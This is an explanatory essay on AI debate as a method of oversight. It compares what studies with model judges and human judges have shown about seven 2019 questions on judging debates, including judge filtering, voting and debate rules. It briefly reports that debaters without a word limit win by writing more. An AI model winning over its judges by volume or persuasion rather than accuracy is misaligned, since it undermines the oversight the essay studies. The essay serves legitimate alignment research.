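*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists seven questions about human judges. A study with model judges can help answer them only when its result concerns the questions debated or the debate format, which are the same for any reader, and doesn't depend on the judge. By that standard, studies with model judges have partly answered two of the seven and fully answered none.

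| Question from 2019 | Studies with model judges | Studies with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How skilled are people by default? | Untouched | Partly answered |
| 2. Can we tell good judges from bad? | Untouched | Partly answered |
| 3. Does judging ability carry over between domains? | Untouched | Untouched |
| 4. Can we train people to judge better? | Untouched | Tried, with no untrained group for comparison |
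| 5. What questions are people better at answering? | Partly answered | Partly answered |
| 6. Can restrictions make debates easier to judge? | Partly answered | Partly answered |
| 7. How can people judge better together? | Untouched | Partly answered |

**Default skill.** Only experiments with human judges can show how well untrained people judge. The nearest figure is 58.6%, which people scored after debates on technical subjects, without screening or practice. The 2019 article also suggested tests of known prejudices. Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent out about 5,000 résumés and found that employers responded differently to White-sounding and African American-sounding names. Having people judge a debate about such a résumé could show whether pointing out the prejudice removes it. A model judge's verdict would show the model's prejudices, which might differ from an employer's.

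The main human evidence on separating good judges from bad ones comes from Khan and colleagues' filter, which kept people who agreed with the consensus. Studies of models suggest that judges could also be filtered, without knowing the correct answers, by how often they change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. Across the eight models in the 2026 audit, less accurate judges did this more often, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and verdict changes. Researchers could try this filter on people, though the result comes from one test and a small group of models.

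The biggest gap is evidence on whether people who judge well in one domain also judge well in others, because trusting a judge on new questions depends on it. Testing this would require giving the same people debates on several subjects and checking whether the best judges on one are also the best on the others. The audit's results for models are discouraging, since the best judge changed from one collection to the next.

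Training on correct answers improved model judges at Anthropic and in the experiments of Khan and colleagues. People don't learn in the same way, so we can infer little from this about whether practice, debiasing exercises or argument mapping would help human judges. The people in the 2024 study practised for weeks, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

Across nine tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helps most when it gives the judge evidence from a text she hasn't read. That should hold for people too, and the results with human judges fit it. Debate helped them a lot on questions about stories they couldn't read, and less on technical subjects without verified quotes. Studies with model judges haven't addressed whether people reason better when a question is worded differently, for example with frequencies instead of probabilities.

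Model judges have been most useful for studying restrictions on debate, because researchers can change one rule at a time. Experiments with them showed that verified quotes help and that debaters without a word limit will win by writing more. Human evidence is consistent with both findings. Human judges in 2024 relied heavily on quotes, and the AI persuaders lost their lead when they had to write short messages. But a word limit that makes a debater less persuasive doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate. Some rules, such as whether the judge may ask questions and how many rounds to allow, also affected human and model judges differently.

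**Judging together.** In 2024, voting helped people much more than it helped copies of one model, so tests with model judges alone would have given the wrong answer about how much it helps people. Voting helps less when judges make the same errors, and Yang and colleagues found that the errors of repeated votes by the same model had a correlation between 0.66 and 0.97. Under their formula, if each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time when errors are independent, but only 80.5% when the correlation is 0.7. Mixing different models didn't make the errors independent either. People's errors in the debate studies were much closer to independent, but those people had no shared opinion about the stories or technical subjects they were judging. On a question where most people hold the same mistaken belief, their votes might be as correlated as a model's.
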